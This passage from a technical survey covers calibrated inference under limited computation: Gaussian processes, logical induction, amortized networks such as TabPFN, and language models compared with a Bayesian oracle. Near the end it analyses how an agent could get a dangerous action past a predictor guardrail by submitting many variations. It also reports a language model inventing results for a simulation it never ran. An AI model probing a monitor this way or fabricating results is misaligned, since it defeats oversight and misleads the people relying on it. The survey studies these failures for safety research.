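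One such solver is multigrid, which solves a coarser version of the problem and uses the result to correct its solution to the full one. Deriving its error bars by hand is laborious, so Hegde and colleagues wrote software that computes them from the solver's ordinary code. On temperature data with 36,450 training points, the multigrid version's prediction error fell much faster than that of Gauss–Seidel or of conjugate gradients, a method the theorem still doesn't cover. The multigrid error then leveled off at about the error conjugate gradients had reached by the end of their run.

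Vyas, Hegde and Cockayne (2025), in *Randomised Postiterations for Calibrated BayesCG*, try to calibrate conjugate gradients directly. Their method runs extra steps to learn about the remaining error, then returns a randomly perturbed estimate whose errors match its error bars. It satisfies a weaker definition of calibration, which concerns only the overall size of the error. They acknowledge that the agent could use the extra steps to improve the estimate instead, but reply that calibrated error bars are sometimes more useful than a slightly better but still poor estimate, for instance when the result is used in further calculations. The objection seems stronger for a single report to a person, because random noise makes an estimate less accurate.

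Error bars are also too wide in some other fast approximations. Product-of-experts models split the data among many small Gaussian processes and combine their predictions, but the combined variances are too large. Ong, Barucca and colleagues propose a correction in *Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models* (2026) and report that it reduces this problem without making predictions less accurate.

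### How far this answers the two questions

These Gaussian processes come as close to passing both tests as any method covered so far. When choosing a method, a designer can put a value on each step. Suppose the agent starts with station A and loses one point per unit of squared error at the midpoint. Using station B as well reduces the expected loss by 0.219 points, so the second step is worthwhile if the time it takes is worth less than that. When the directions don't depend on the readings, the designer can work this out before any readings arrive. For reporting, a person can take a calibrated solver's error bars at face value if the model is right.

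Even here, the agent can't tell how much of its uncertainty more computation would remove, because it knows only the total uncertainty from limited data and unfinished computation. Narrowing a wide interval might take more computation steps or another weather station. Calculating the exact benefit of one more step requires most of the work of taking it, so on a large problem the designer would have to estimate the benefit by extrapolating from the steps so far.

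The guarantees also depend on the model. The variance formula doesn't contain the readings, so a strange reading can't widen the error bars. If station A's thermometer breaks and reads 101 degrees above normal instead of 1, the one-step estimate at the midpoint jumps from 0.64 to 64.6, while the variance stays at 0.488. *Computation-Aware Robust Gaussian Processes* shows that one outlier can distort the original method's posterior without limit. Sinaga, Martinelli and Kaski (2025), in *Robust and Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, add an updating rule that is less sensitive to outliers, and argue that approximation can worsen the damage from outliers.

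The method also requires Gaussian noise. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether each patient recovered, the exact posterior is no longer Gaussian. *Accelerating Non-Conjugate Gaussian Processes By Trading Off Computation For Uncertainty* (2023) extends the method to such data by solving several related regression problems in turn. The agent must then approximate the posterior's shape as well as the solution to each problem.

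The unfinished computation must be a linear system, and this requirement is the hardest to relax. The agent knows the system's equations and has a suitable prior over their solution, so it can estimate the likely size of its remaining error without knowing the answer. It has no comparable formula for the error of a Markov chain that may be stuck in one region of the posterior, or of an unfinished search through the possible assignments to a logical formula's variables.

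## Logical induction and probabilities for facts not yet computed

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) covers a much wider range of unfinished calculations than linear systems. Its algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language such as arithmetic, including statements about what a long-running program will output. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the limit as computing time goes to infinity.

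### Uncertainty about what follows from known facts

Suppose an agent has a program that computes the digits of π but hasn't run it far enough to know whether the 87,653rd digit is a 7. The agent already has everything it needs to work out the answer, so observing the world won't help. Garrabrant and colleagues call this logical uncertainty, as opposed to empirical uncertainty about something like a coin toss.

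Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about a fact that an agent could compute but hasn't. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and the agent must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the probability must be zero. A coherent agent can therefore never assign a probability of 10%, although that seems the sensible answer for someone who hasn't done the calculation.

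The Dutch book argument is just as demanding. If the agent gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%, anyone who has calculated the digit can pay 10 cents for a bet that pays \$1 and be sure of a 90-cent profit. The agent loses only because the bettor has done more computing. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard that considers only bettors with limited computation and lets the agent lose a limited amount to each.

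### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

Each day, the agent sets a price between \$0 and \$1 for every statement, and this price is its stated probability that the statement is true. A share in a statement is worth \$1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Aaronson's *Stuff That’s Happened* describes this as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures". A separate program slowly proves theorems, and by day $n$ it has produced a finite list $D_n$ of them.

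The traders are also programs. They can see the prices and decide how many shares to buy or sell, but a trader's running time on day $n$ can grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$. To judge how well a trader is doing, we value its cash and shares in every world that is still plausible. A plausible world is an assignment of true or false to all statements that makes everything in $D_n$ true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Let $W(T_i)$ be the value in world $W$ of the trades made on day $i$, including the cash paid or received. The trader exploits the agent if the set of values

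$$\Big\{\,W(T_1)+\dots+W(T_n)\;:\;n\ge1,\ W\text{ plausible on day }n\Big\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a bounded amount and its possible profit grows forever. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the agent.

For example, suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof arrives on day 20, the trader has never risked more than \$10. After 1,000 days it is ahead by \$500, and its profit keeps growing, so this agent fails the criterion.

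A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of two statements is true, but don't settle which. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for \$5. Once it has been proved that at least one is true, the shares are worth at least \$10 in every plausible world. The trader only needs to know how the two statements are related, not what either means.

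### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm has to set prices that withstand every fast trader, including ones that react to the prices themselves. On each day $n$, it does the following:

1. It takes the first $n$ traders from a list that includes every polynomial-time trader.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of \$1, \$2, \$3 and so on, and scales down their trades so that no copy can lose more than its budget in any plausible world.
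3. It combines the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ a weight of $2^{-k-b}$.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars that day, whichever statements are true.

Such prices exist because the number of shares a trader buys must change continuously with the prices. Suppose the combined trader buys $0.3-p$ shares of a statement at price $p$, where a negative number means selling. At 30 cents it doesn't trade, so it can't profit. If it would buy at every price, the algorithm sets the price to \$1, where a buyer has nothing to gain. With many statements, the trader's demand for one can depend on the prices of the others, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for all of them at once. Without continuity, suitable prices might not exist. For example, if a statement claims that its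 own price is below 50 cents, a trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above would profit at any price.

The daily gains add up to less than \$1, so the combined trader can't exploit the agent. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, so could one of its copies with a large enough budget. The combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of those profits and lose at most \$2 in total from the other copies, so its gains would also be unlimited, which contradicts the \$1 limit. Therefore no trader can exploit the agent, and the algorithm satisfies the criterion.

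The same argument shows that the protection can be weak at any particular time. It limits a copy's profit only to $3\times2^{k+b}$ dollars, which is about $8\times10^{30}$ dollars for the hundredth trader on the list with a budget of \$1. The search for prices is also extremely slow because it works by brute force. With 60 statements priced in whole cents, there are about $10^{120}$ combinations of prices.

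### A digit too far away to compute

Garrabrant and colleagues use a list of statements that distant digits of π are 7s, with the positions chosen by the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that the agent has to assign each statement a probability long before anyone can compute the digit.

Suppose the price of the $n$th statement on day $n$ keeps falling below 8 cents. A trader can buy a share whenever this happens, waiting for someone to compute that digit before buying another to limit its risk. If 10% of the digits it bets on are 7s, it earns at least 2 cents per share on average, or about \$200 over 10,000 purchases, and its profit grows without limit. If the price keeps rising above 12 cents, another trader can profit by selling. The same argument works for any fixed gap from 10 cents, so the price of the $n$th statement on day $n$ must approach 10 cents as $n$ grows. After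 a digit has been computed, the price of its statement goes to \$0 or \$1.

This result requires that no polynomial-time rule, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out an infinite subset of the statements in which the long-run frequency of 7s differs from 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues assume this about π rather than proving it. If such a rule could find positions where 7s occurred 30% of the time, with no further pattern among them, the prices for those positions would approach 30 cents instead.

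The 10% reports are calibrated but have no sharpness, since 10% is also the base rate. The agent can do much better where a pattern exists. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. The agent can check each input only by running the program, which takes longer for each successive input. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-$n$ price of "the output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches \$1 as $n$ grows, even if the run for that input takes until day $2^n$. The same holds for any list of provable statements that a fast program can write out, however long the proofs are.

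### What the calibration theorems guarantee

The calibration theorem applies to any list of statements that a fast program can generate, provided the axioms prove or disprove each one. Suppose the agent gives infinitely many of these statements probabilities between 75% and 85% on their assigned days. If the fraction of them that are true converges, it converges to a value between 75% and 85%. If the fraction doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often.

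Exact posteriors are calibrated only if the truth is drawn from the agent's prior. This theorem doesn't assume that, because a persistent error would let some trader make money. It does assume that the axioms are consistent.

A calibrated agent can still ignore obvious information. Suppose an agent has to price claims that randomly chosen 1,000-digit numbers are prime, and it has no time to test them. About 1 in 2,300 is prime, so an agent that always states this frequency is calibrated. But no even number or multiple of 5 of that size is prime, so the frequency is about 1 in 920 among numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and zero among the rest. A trader that looks only at the last digit can make money by trading with this agent.

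A stronger theorem covers such cases. Let $p_i$ be the price of the $i$th statement on day $i$, and let $t_i$ be 1 if the axioms prove it and 0 if they refute it. The agent's average bias is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n}w_i\,(p_i-t_i)}{\sum_{i\le n}w_i}.$$

The weights $w_i$ lie between 0 and 1 and pick out the statements we want to check, such as those about numbers ending in 7. They can come from any polynomial-time rule that depends continuously on the prices, as long as their sum is infinite. The theorem guarantees that the bias comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, so if it converges, it converges to zero.

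The bias may not converge if the answers come in large clusters. Suppose the statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each group is entirely true if a particular distant digit of π is even and entirely false if it is odd. An agent that can't predict those digits should give every statement 50%. If the fourth group is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 statements are true. If the fifth is false, at most 10% of the first 11,111 are. The agent looks badly calibrated both times, although 50% was the best probability it could state.

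Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the bias converges to zero if the agent gets enough feedback. The selected statements must be far enough apart for a fast program to work out each answer before the agent has to assign a probability to the next statement. This condition is sensible for checking any forecaster, since a thousand questions that all depend on one unknown fact provide little evidence about calibration.

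### Why coherence comes only in the limit

The price of each statement converges, and the limiting prices are exactly coherent. The limit is \$1 for provable statements, \$0 for refutable ones, and strictly between the two for statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

On any given day the prices may be incoherent, because coherent prices would require the agent to know every logical consequence of its axioms, and no program can work this out for all statements of arithmetic. The criterion also tolerates any finite number of mistakes, because a trader can make only a finite amount of money from them.

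When exactly one of several claims is true, the agent can learn that their probabilities should add up to 100% long before it knows which one is true. For example, the slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$, and the sum of the prices of these three claims on day $n$ approaches \$1. If the sum kept rising above \$1.05, a trader could sell one share of each claim, wait for the program to finish, and gain at least 5 cents each time.

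These guarantees don't make the probability an agent gives on any particular day reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether an agent satisfies the logical induction criterion. An agent could set every price to zero for the first trillion days and still satisfy it.

No program can calculate how long to wait for a good answer to every question. Suppose we could compute, for any statement and any margin of error, a deadline after which the price would stay within that margin of \$1 if the statement were provable. We could then decide whether any statement was provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price ever fell outside a margin after its deadline. We would eventually find a proof if the statement were provable, and otherwise the price would eventually fall outside some margin after its deadline, because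 an unprovable statement has a limiting price below \$1. But no program can decide provability for all statements of arithmetic. This argument doesn't rule out computing deadlines for a restricted class of questions.

Any computable agent is also limited in what it can learn. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true but unprovable from the agent's axioms, its price will never converge to \$1, however many examples the agent checks. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can both be coherent in the limit and become certain of every true generalization by seeing its instances. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) also studies what computable inductive logics can't do.

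### What a designer can use

Logical induction doesn't help a designer weigh accuracy against computation when choosing a method, because an agent that needs a trillion days to reach sensible probabilities satisfies the criterion just as well as one that needs ten. The algorithm also can't choose what to compute. A designer who needs a probability for Goldbach's conjecture can't make it concentrate on related statements, or stop when further work would no longer change a decision.

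Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm isn't meant for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's theory of induction, an uncomputable ideal for predicting observations. The basic idea of that theory, weighting many predictors by their accuracy and simplicity, is now common in machine learning. They suggest that a practical counterpart to their algorithm might cover a limited domain, use only very fast traders, and find approximately stable prices with a standard optimizer. They left open whether this would work well.

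The definition allows such variants. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, notes that the polynomial-time limit isn't crucial. A stricter limit would allow a faster algorithm, but its prices would withstand only simpler trading strategies. In an online discussion titled *I thought Diffractor’s result was pretty troubling for the logical induction criterion*, one participant sees no intuitive reason to prefer the original criterion to a weaker version.

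The criterion is more useful to a designer for finding errors. She can collect mathematical questions that the agent answered before anyone calculated the results, then look for a simple betting rule that would have made money at the agent's stated probabilities. If a rule chosen on half of the questions also makes money on the other half, the agent is probably missing a pattern that takes little computation to find. If she finds no such rule, that is weaker evidence that the agent isn't missing such a pattern, because she can try only a few rules on a finite set of questions.

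To rely on a single reported probability, the designer would also need a limit on its error. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) shows how she could use one to judge statements such as "the exact probability is between 60% and 80%", which are already true or false given the data but may take too much computation to settle. If the predictor reports 70% and its error is at most 3 percentage points, the exact probability must be between 67% and 73%, so the statement is true. In the paper, the error limit holds with high probability and depends on how much computation the predictor uses. But the paper only defines the limit, so the designer still has to find its value for her own system.

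## Networks trained in advance to output posteriors

Samplers, variational fits and Gaussian processes start a new calculation for each data set. In amortized inference, a designer does most of the computing before real data arrive, by training a neural network on simulated problems. The network can then compute a posterior for each new data set in a fraction of a second. Its probabilities are calibrated if training went well and the real problems resemble the simulated ones, so a designer needs to know how the network fails when the real problems differ.

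### Training on simulated truths

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a biologist who has found a new insect species and wants to predict the length of the next specimen. The first three are 16, 12 and 15 cm long. Species' average lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm. Within a species, individual lengths have a standard deviation of 2 cm. Bayes' rule gives a prediction of 13.8 cm for the next insect, with a standard deviation of 2.3 cm. The prediction is a little below the average of the three specimens because most species are smaller.

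A designer can train a network to make such predictions without ever calculating a posterior:

1. Draw a species' average length from the prior.
2. Draw four insects from that species.
3. Give the network the first three lengths, and have it output a mean and a standard deviation for the fourth.
4. Compute the log score of this prediction against the actual fourth length, and adjust the network's weights slightly to improve it.

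After repeating this for many simulated species, the biologist freezes the weights. She then enters three real measurements and gets a prediction from one pass through the network. In Binz and colleagues' example, the trained network's predictions closely resembled those of exact inference.

To see why this works, consider all the simulated cases that share the same data $D$. The simulator draws truths and data together, so among these cases the outcome $y$ follows the exact posterior prediction $p(y\mid D)$. If the network outputs $q(y\mid D)$, its average log loss is

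$$-\sum_y p(y\mid D)\ln q(y\mid D)=-\sum_y p(y\mid D)\ln p(y\mid D)+D(p\,\|\,q).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network, and the second is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. A sufficiently flexible network that reaches the lowest possible loss therefore outputs the exact posterior prediction for the training prior, so it is calibrated on problems drawn from that prior, as exact posteriors are.

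Training these networks minimizes $D(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p$ is the true posterior and $q$ is the network's approximation. This is the reverse of the divergence that makes ordinary variational fits too narrow. Minimizing it requires averaging over the unknown posterior, which the simulations already make possible because each simulated parameter value is a draw from the posterior given the data generated from it.

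Log loss also favors calibration in a network too small to reproduce the posterior. Suppose it reports 90% in a group of cases where the event happens 80% of the time. Lowering those reports to 80% would reduce its average loss on them from 0.54 to 0.50, so training pushes the reports toward 80%. In practice, a network may still miss its target because it is not flexible enough, it saw too few simulated data sets, or the optimizer did not find the best weights (*TabCUQ*, 2026).

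### What a small network learns to ignore

Training minimizes the average loss, so a network with limited capacity does best by being accurate on the questions that come up most often in training. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, propose that people's minds work this way too. In the urn experiments, people give too little weight to the evidence, but in other experiments they give too little weight to the prior. The theory addresses this puzzle, which a penalty on updating can't explain.

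The best-known example of the second error is an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, described in Dasgupta (2019), *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*. People read about Jack, a careful man who likes carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and judged how likely he was to be an engineer. One group was told that he was one of 100 people, 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other group was told the reverse. Their average answers were 50% and 55%, respectively. By Bayes' rule, the odds should have differed by a factor of 5.4, as they would for answers of 50% and 84%.

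An invented example shows how limited capacity could produce both errors. A network has to judge which of two bags a chip came from, but it can use only the prior probability of each bag or the color of the chip, not both. In the first set of training problems, one bag has a prior of 90%, and the chip's color points to the right bag 60% of the time. In the second set, these numbers are swapped. The table gives the expected Brier scores.

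| Training problems | Exact posterior | Prior only | Color only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior, weak evidence | 0.089 | 0.090 | 0.240 |
| Weak prior, strong evidence | 0.089 | 0.240 | 0.090 |

A network trained on the first set learns to ignore the color, which makes its score only slightly worse. A network trained on the second learns to ignore the prior. Each is calibrated on the set it was trained on. If both are given a new problem in which a bag has a prior of 10% and the color favors it by 9 to 1, the exact answer is 50%, but the first network reports 10% and the second 90%.

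Dasgupta and colleagues tested this prediction by varying which questions people were asked within a single task. Depending on the questions, people came to underweight either the prior or the evidence. This supports the theory better than a match with old experiments does, because researchers have to guess what the people in those experiments had experienced beforehand.

*The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) uses the same idea to explain belief bias. People's probability judgments are closer to Bayes' rule when the numbers in a problem are believable than when, for instance, it states that half of all people have pneumonia. A general-purpose algorithm for Bayes' rule would handle both kinds of problem equally well, but a network whose training rarely included such a high rate of pneumonia might not. People also appear to reuse specific answers. In experiments described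 in Dasgupta's *Précis for Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, people's answers to a second question about a scene depended systematically on the first question, as if they had kept a summary of their earlier inference.

### Storing, running and training an algorithm

Resource-rational models usually count only the computation needed to run an algorithm, such as the number of samples. Binz and colleagues also count the number of bits needed to store it. Both are adjustable in a network. Limiting the information in its weights reduces the bits needed to store the algorithm, and limiting the number of hidden units, which hold intermediate results, reduces the computation needed to run it.

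Limiting either a network's hidden units or the bits in its weights has produced familiar human shortcuts. Dasgupta and colleagues found that a network with a single hidden unit both underreacted to evidence and neglected base rates. Binz and colleagues limited the bits in the weights of a network that made decisions from several clues. It learned to rely on one clue when it was given the clues' order of importance, and to weight them equally when it was given only whether each clue was a good or bad sign. The two restrictions are harder to separate than these results suggest, because removing hidden units also removes weights.

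A designer also has to account for the time spent on initial training. If training takes 100 hours and a Markov chain would take 10 minutes per data set, the network saves time overall after 600 data sets. The designer also has to accept what *Everything Is Prediction* calls the amortization gap, the extra loss from using one network for every data set instead of fitting each one separately. Amortization is therefore a good choice for many similar questions but a poor one for a single important question.

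The method also needs only examples, without a formula for the prior or likelihood. Binz and colleagues point out that a large database of insect measurements could replace the simulator. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) applies this idea to psychology, using a model that learns the statistical patterns of realistic problems. Across 15 experiments, the model predicted people's choices better than several established cognitive models.

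### Prior-fitted networks in 2026

The most successful general-purpose networks of this kind work on tables. Müller and colleagues introduced prior-fitted networks in 2021, and TabPFN is the best-known family. The network takes a table, such as patients with known outcomes, and a new row, such as a patient whose outcome is unknown, and outputs a probability for each possible outcome. According to *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), designers train the network on millions of synthetic tables drawn from a prior they choose, which includes random causal models and random neural networks.

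The first TabPFN could handle up to 1,000 rows. Prior Labs' technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives a limit of a million for the September 2026 version. That version ranks first of 52 methods on ScoringBench, which uses proper scoring rules to judge whole predicted distributions for numerical outcomes, and it beat the best conventional method there in 91% of comparisons. These are the developer's own results, and a proper score alone doesn't show how well calibrated the network is.

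*TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested TabPFN on features that other networks had extracted from data such as images. Fine-tuning those networks for a task can worsen their calibration. Replacing their final layer with TabPFN substantially reduced the calibration error without further training. According to the paper, earlier studies of such replacements rarely measured calibration.

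Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, measured how close a trained network comes to its exact target. Current training priors are too complicated for this, so they kept realistic columns but generated the outcomes with a small random neural network, whose posterior they could approximate with 24 Markov chains per table. The prior-fitted network's log loss was nearly as good as that of the chains. The gap was largest on small tables when all sizes were equally common in training, and on large tables when small ones dominated. The theory of learning to infer predicts this pattern for a network that concentrates on frequent problems.

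Hülskamp and colleagues also trained groups of networks that differed only in their random starting points and simulated tables. With more training tables, the error from limited data fell steadily, but the networks continued to disagree. Even with the most tables, pairs of small networks chose different categories for 7.6% of real test rows, down from 9.1% with about 10,000 tables. Making the networks larger reduced the disagreement only slowly. The researchers suspect that the networks disagree mostly on rows that are rare under the training prior, which contribute little to the training loss.

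Averaging the networks helps with these rows. At full size, an ensemble of eight networks outperformed its average member on all 51 data sets in one benchmark. The ensemble performed about as well as the official model, although each member had 27.5% of that model's training steps. Training the members in parallel took about 37% of the official model's training time but 2.2 times as many steps in total. Whether the ensemble is the resource-rational choice therefore depends on whether the designer is short of time or processors.

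### When simulations are expensive

Prior-fitted networks can keep training on new simulated tables because the tables are quick to generate. Scientists who use the same approach with a physics or biology simulator may have to wait minutes or hours for each run. With few simulations, a flexible network can fit chance patterns in its training set and output overconfident posteriors.

In *A Trust Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?* (2022), Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues tested several families of methods for inferring a simulator's settings from its output. All of them could produce overconfident posteriors, though ensembles were more reliable. Delaunoy and colleagues then proposed adding a penalty during training that makes the network's posteriors less confident when simulations are few but still lets them approach the exact posterior as simulations are added.

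Other researchers have focused on detecting and correcting overconfidence after training, using checks such as simulation-based calibration and corrections such as the widening method of Cai and colleagues. Amortized inference makes these checks and corrections much faster because a trained network needs only one pass for each posterior. Running the simulations then takes the most computation.

### Outside the training prior

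All these tests use data from the training prior, so they can't show what will happen when real data come from a different distribution. Suppose the biologist finds a giant species with an average length of 30 cm, and the first three specimens also average 30 cm. Two things can go wrong.

First, the prior is misleading. An exact Bayesian with this prior would predict 27.4 cm for the next insect, and the nominal 95% interval would contain the insect's length only about 83% of the time. Second, the network may not output this prediction. An average length of 30 cm is more than six standard deviations above the prior mean, so a million simulated species would almost certainly include none like it. Training has never corrected the network's output for such inputs, so that output could be far from 27.4 cm.

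Hülskamp and colleagues divide a deployed network's total error similarly. It includes the error even an exact Bayesian would make with so little data, the network's failure to match the exact posterior, and the mismatch between the training prior and real problems. Better training addresses only the failure to match the posterior. A network may still generalize well to problems that are unusual under its training prior, but training doesn't guarantee this.

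The simplest check is to compare the new data with simulated data. The three giant insects would fail this check immediately. A second check, which doesn't require knowing the right answers, is to run several independently trained networks and see whether they agree. Hülskamp and colleagues found more disagreement on data sets outside the training prior. But agreement is weak evidence of safety, because the networks all learned from the same prior and may share its errors.

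If a check fails, the agent can compute more. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes slower inference refining a fast amortized guess when the situation is new, the input is ambiguous or accuracy is especially important. An artificial agent could start a Markov chain at the network's answer, or apply importance weights to draws from the network's posterior. Both methods require a formula for the likelihood, which many simulators lack, and they correct only the difference between the network's posterior and the exact one. For the giant insects, unlimited computation would bring the prediction only to 27.4 cm, and reaching 30 cm would require a better prior or more specimens.

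Besides the standard TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs offers a slower version that uses more computation per query and a smaller, faster version that uses less. On a benchmark that includes difficult cases, such as predicting for a hospital absent from the training rows, the slower version gains 20 Elo points, equivalent to beating the standard version in about 53% of comparisons. The faster version runs three times as fast as the standard one but loses 40 points, equivalent to winning about 44% of comparisons. Many designers would accept that loss for the extra speed. Heavily tuned conventional networks still do best on the benchmark's grouped, time-ordered and large data sets, although Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on grouped and time-ordered sets with at most 100,000 rows.

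### A predictor that estimates the probability of harm

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose using amortized inference on a far larger scale. Their system, Scientist AI, would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities but would have no goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action causes serious harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

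Such a system has to reason from effects back to causes. The probability of rain given wet grass can be harder to estimate than the probability of wet grass given rain, because it also depends on how likely the other explanations for wet grass are. The proposal is to train a network once to approximate these calculations, then refine its answers with extra computation when a question arrives. Bengio and colleagues compare this to AlphaGo, the Go program that combined a network's quick estimates with a search through possible moves.

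An average over theories may not be cautious enough for a guardrail. Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 95% and gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while another has a posterior probability of 5% and gives it a 40% chance. The average is 2.1%. An earlier paper by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), proposes searching for plausible theories that predict a high chance of harm and using their estimates as an upper bound on the risk. The guardrail would then treat the risk as 40%. The guarantee that this bound holds assumes that the true theory is among those the system considers, and the search would miss any theory to which the network wrongly gives almost no probability.

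This requires amortized inference to be accurate where it is usually weakest. Suppose one training question in a million concerns a dangerous action, and the network outputs a 1% chance of harm when the exact posterior is 50%. This error adds 1.6 millionths to the average log loss. Correcting every ordinary answer from 50.0% to the exact 50.1% would reduce the loss by 2 millionths, so this trivial improvement would lower the loss slightly more than fixing the one answer that could prevent a disaster.

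The designer can reduce this problem by including dangerous questions much more often in training. The network's target, the exact posterior for each question, stays the same as long as she selects questions without looking at their answers. If she selected cases in which harm occurred, the network would learn to overestimate harm. This method covers only the dangers she can imagine and simulate.

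The 2025 paper proposes a design rather than a finished system. Prior-fitted networks show that part of the design works, since a single network can approximate Bayesian answers across many different tables of data. But these networks learn from synthetic data with known answers, and a prior over theories of the whole world is much harder to write down or simulate than a prior over tables. A guardrail would also need a bound on the network's error, which the 2026 work on a disinterested predictor leaves designers to establish.

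In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Branwen objects to any plan for AI without goals, arguing that agents will outcompete systems that only answer questions because agents are more useful and can learn better by choosing what to do. Using the predictor as a guardrail that approves or blocks an agent's actions partly answers this, since companies could still run agents. But the agent then chooses which actions the predictor evaluates. If the predictor wrongly approves one dangerous action in 10,000, an agent that tries 10,000 independent variations of a dangerous plan has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. A predictor that is well calibrated on ordinary questions could therefore be badly overconfident about the safety of the actions an agent takes.

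## Language models that buy better updates with reasoning and code

The networks in the previous section compute a posterior in a single pass, so every query takes about the same amount of computation. A language model can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, or by writing and running a program. The amount depends on how many tokens (words or parts of words) it generates and which tools it calls. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compares language models with an exact Bayesian reasoner in two games to measure how extra computation affects their updates.

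### Two games with a Bayesian oracle

In 20 Questions, the model has to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, it updates its list of candidates and rates how well each one fits all the answers so far. The ratings, rescaled to sum to 1, are its posterior. Nobody can write down correct likelihoods for every animal and question, so Filbry and colleagues took them from the model itself. They asked it about one animal and one question at a time, then combined these likelihoods by Bayes' rule. If the model considers each of ten answers certain for a yak but only 90% likely for a zebra, the zebra should end up about 35% as probable as the yak. The game tests whether a model's overall judgment agrees with its judgments about single questions, though both could be wrong about real animals.

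ProteinWorld tests models against an external answer. Its proteins, attributes and experiments are invented, so the models can't have seen them in training. The model has to work out which of eight proteins it is examining. It receives the prior, the distribution of each protein's attributes, and a description of how each experiment depends on those attributes.

In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly, and the attributes follow bell curves, so the likelihood has a short formula. In the hard version, the attributes depend on each other, and each experiment gives a noisy result that depends on several of them. The likelihood is then an average over all possible attribute values. It has no exact formula, so the researchers estimated it from 30,000 simulated proteins of each kind.

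Each game had 40 runs. In 20 Questions there were 40 animals and up to 20 questions per run, and in ProteinWorld there were five worlds with eight proteins each and six experiments per run. The researchers compared each model with a Bayesian oracle, a program that applies Bayes' rule to the stated probabilities. For the same evidence, they measured

$$D(p_{\text{oracle}}\,\|\,p_{\text{model}}),$$

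the direction of KL divergence that heavily penalizes ruling out a hypothesis that is still plausible. They also let a second oracle choose its own questions or experiments, and compared how much probability it and the model gave to the right answer. This comparison includes the harm from asking worse questions because of wrong beliefs.

### What reasoning and code add

Without reasoning, all five models that Filbry and colleagues tested diverged substantially from the oracle after only a few pieces of evidence. By the end of both games, the probability they gave the right answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than the oracle's. The older models almost never identified the animal and did no better than guessing in ProteinWorld.

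The newer models often ranked the proteins correctly but gave them the wrong probabilities. In one example with four proteins, a single experiment left two plausible candidates, with correct probabilities of 97% and 3%. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, gave 64% and 36%. An agent that only had to name the most likely protein would make the same choice either way, but anyone relying on the 64% would be far too uncertain about it.

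With reasoning turned on, the same model gave exactly 97% and 3%. It listed the proteins, calculated each likelihood step by step, and applied Bayes' rule. The three newer models that could reason all came close to the exact posterior in the simple ProteinWorld, and Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as well as the oracle. The remaining errors came from arithmetic mistakes or from running out of tokens before finishing the calculation. Reasoning also helped all three models in 20 Questions, where Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions.

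Reasoning wasn't enough for the hard version. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the only model the researchers tested with code, set up the problem correctly and identified Monte Carlo simulation as the right method. But without a tool for running programs, it described a simulation it couldn't have run and made up the results. The researchers also tried telling it not to simulate. The table shows its answers in another four-protein example, after two experiments.

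| Protein | Oracle | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |
| KL divergence from the oracle | 0 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.001 |

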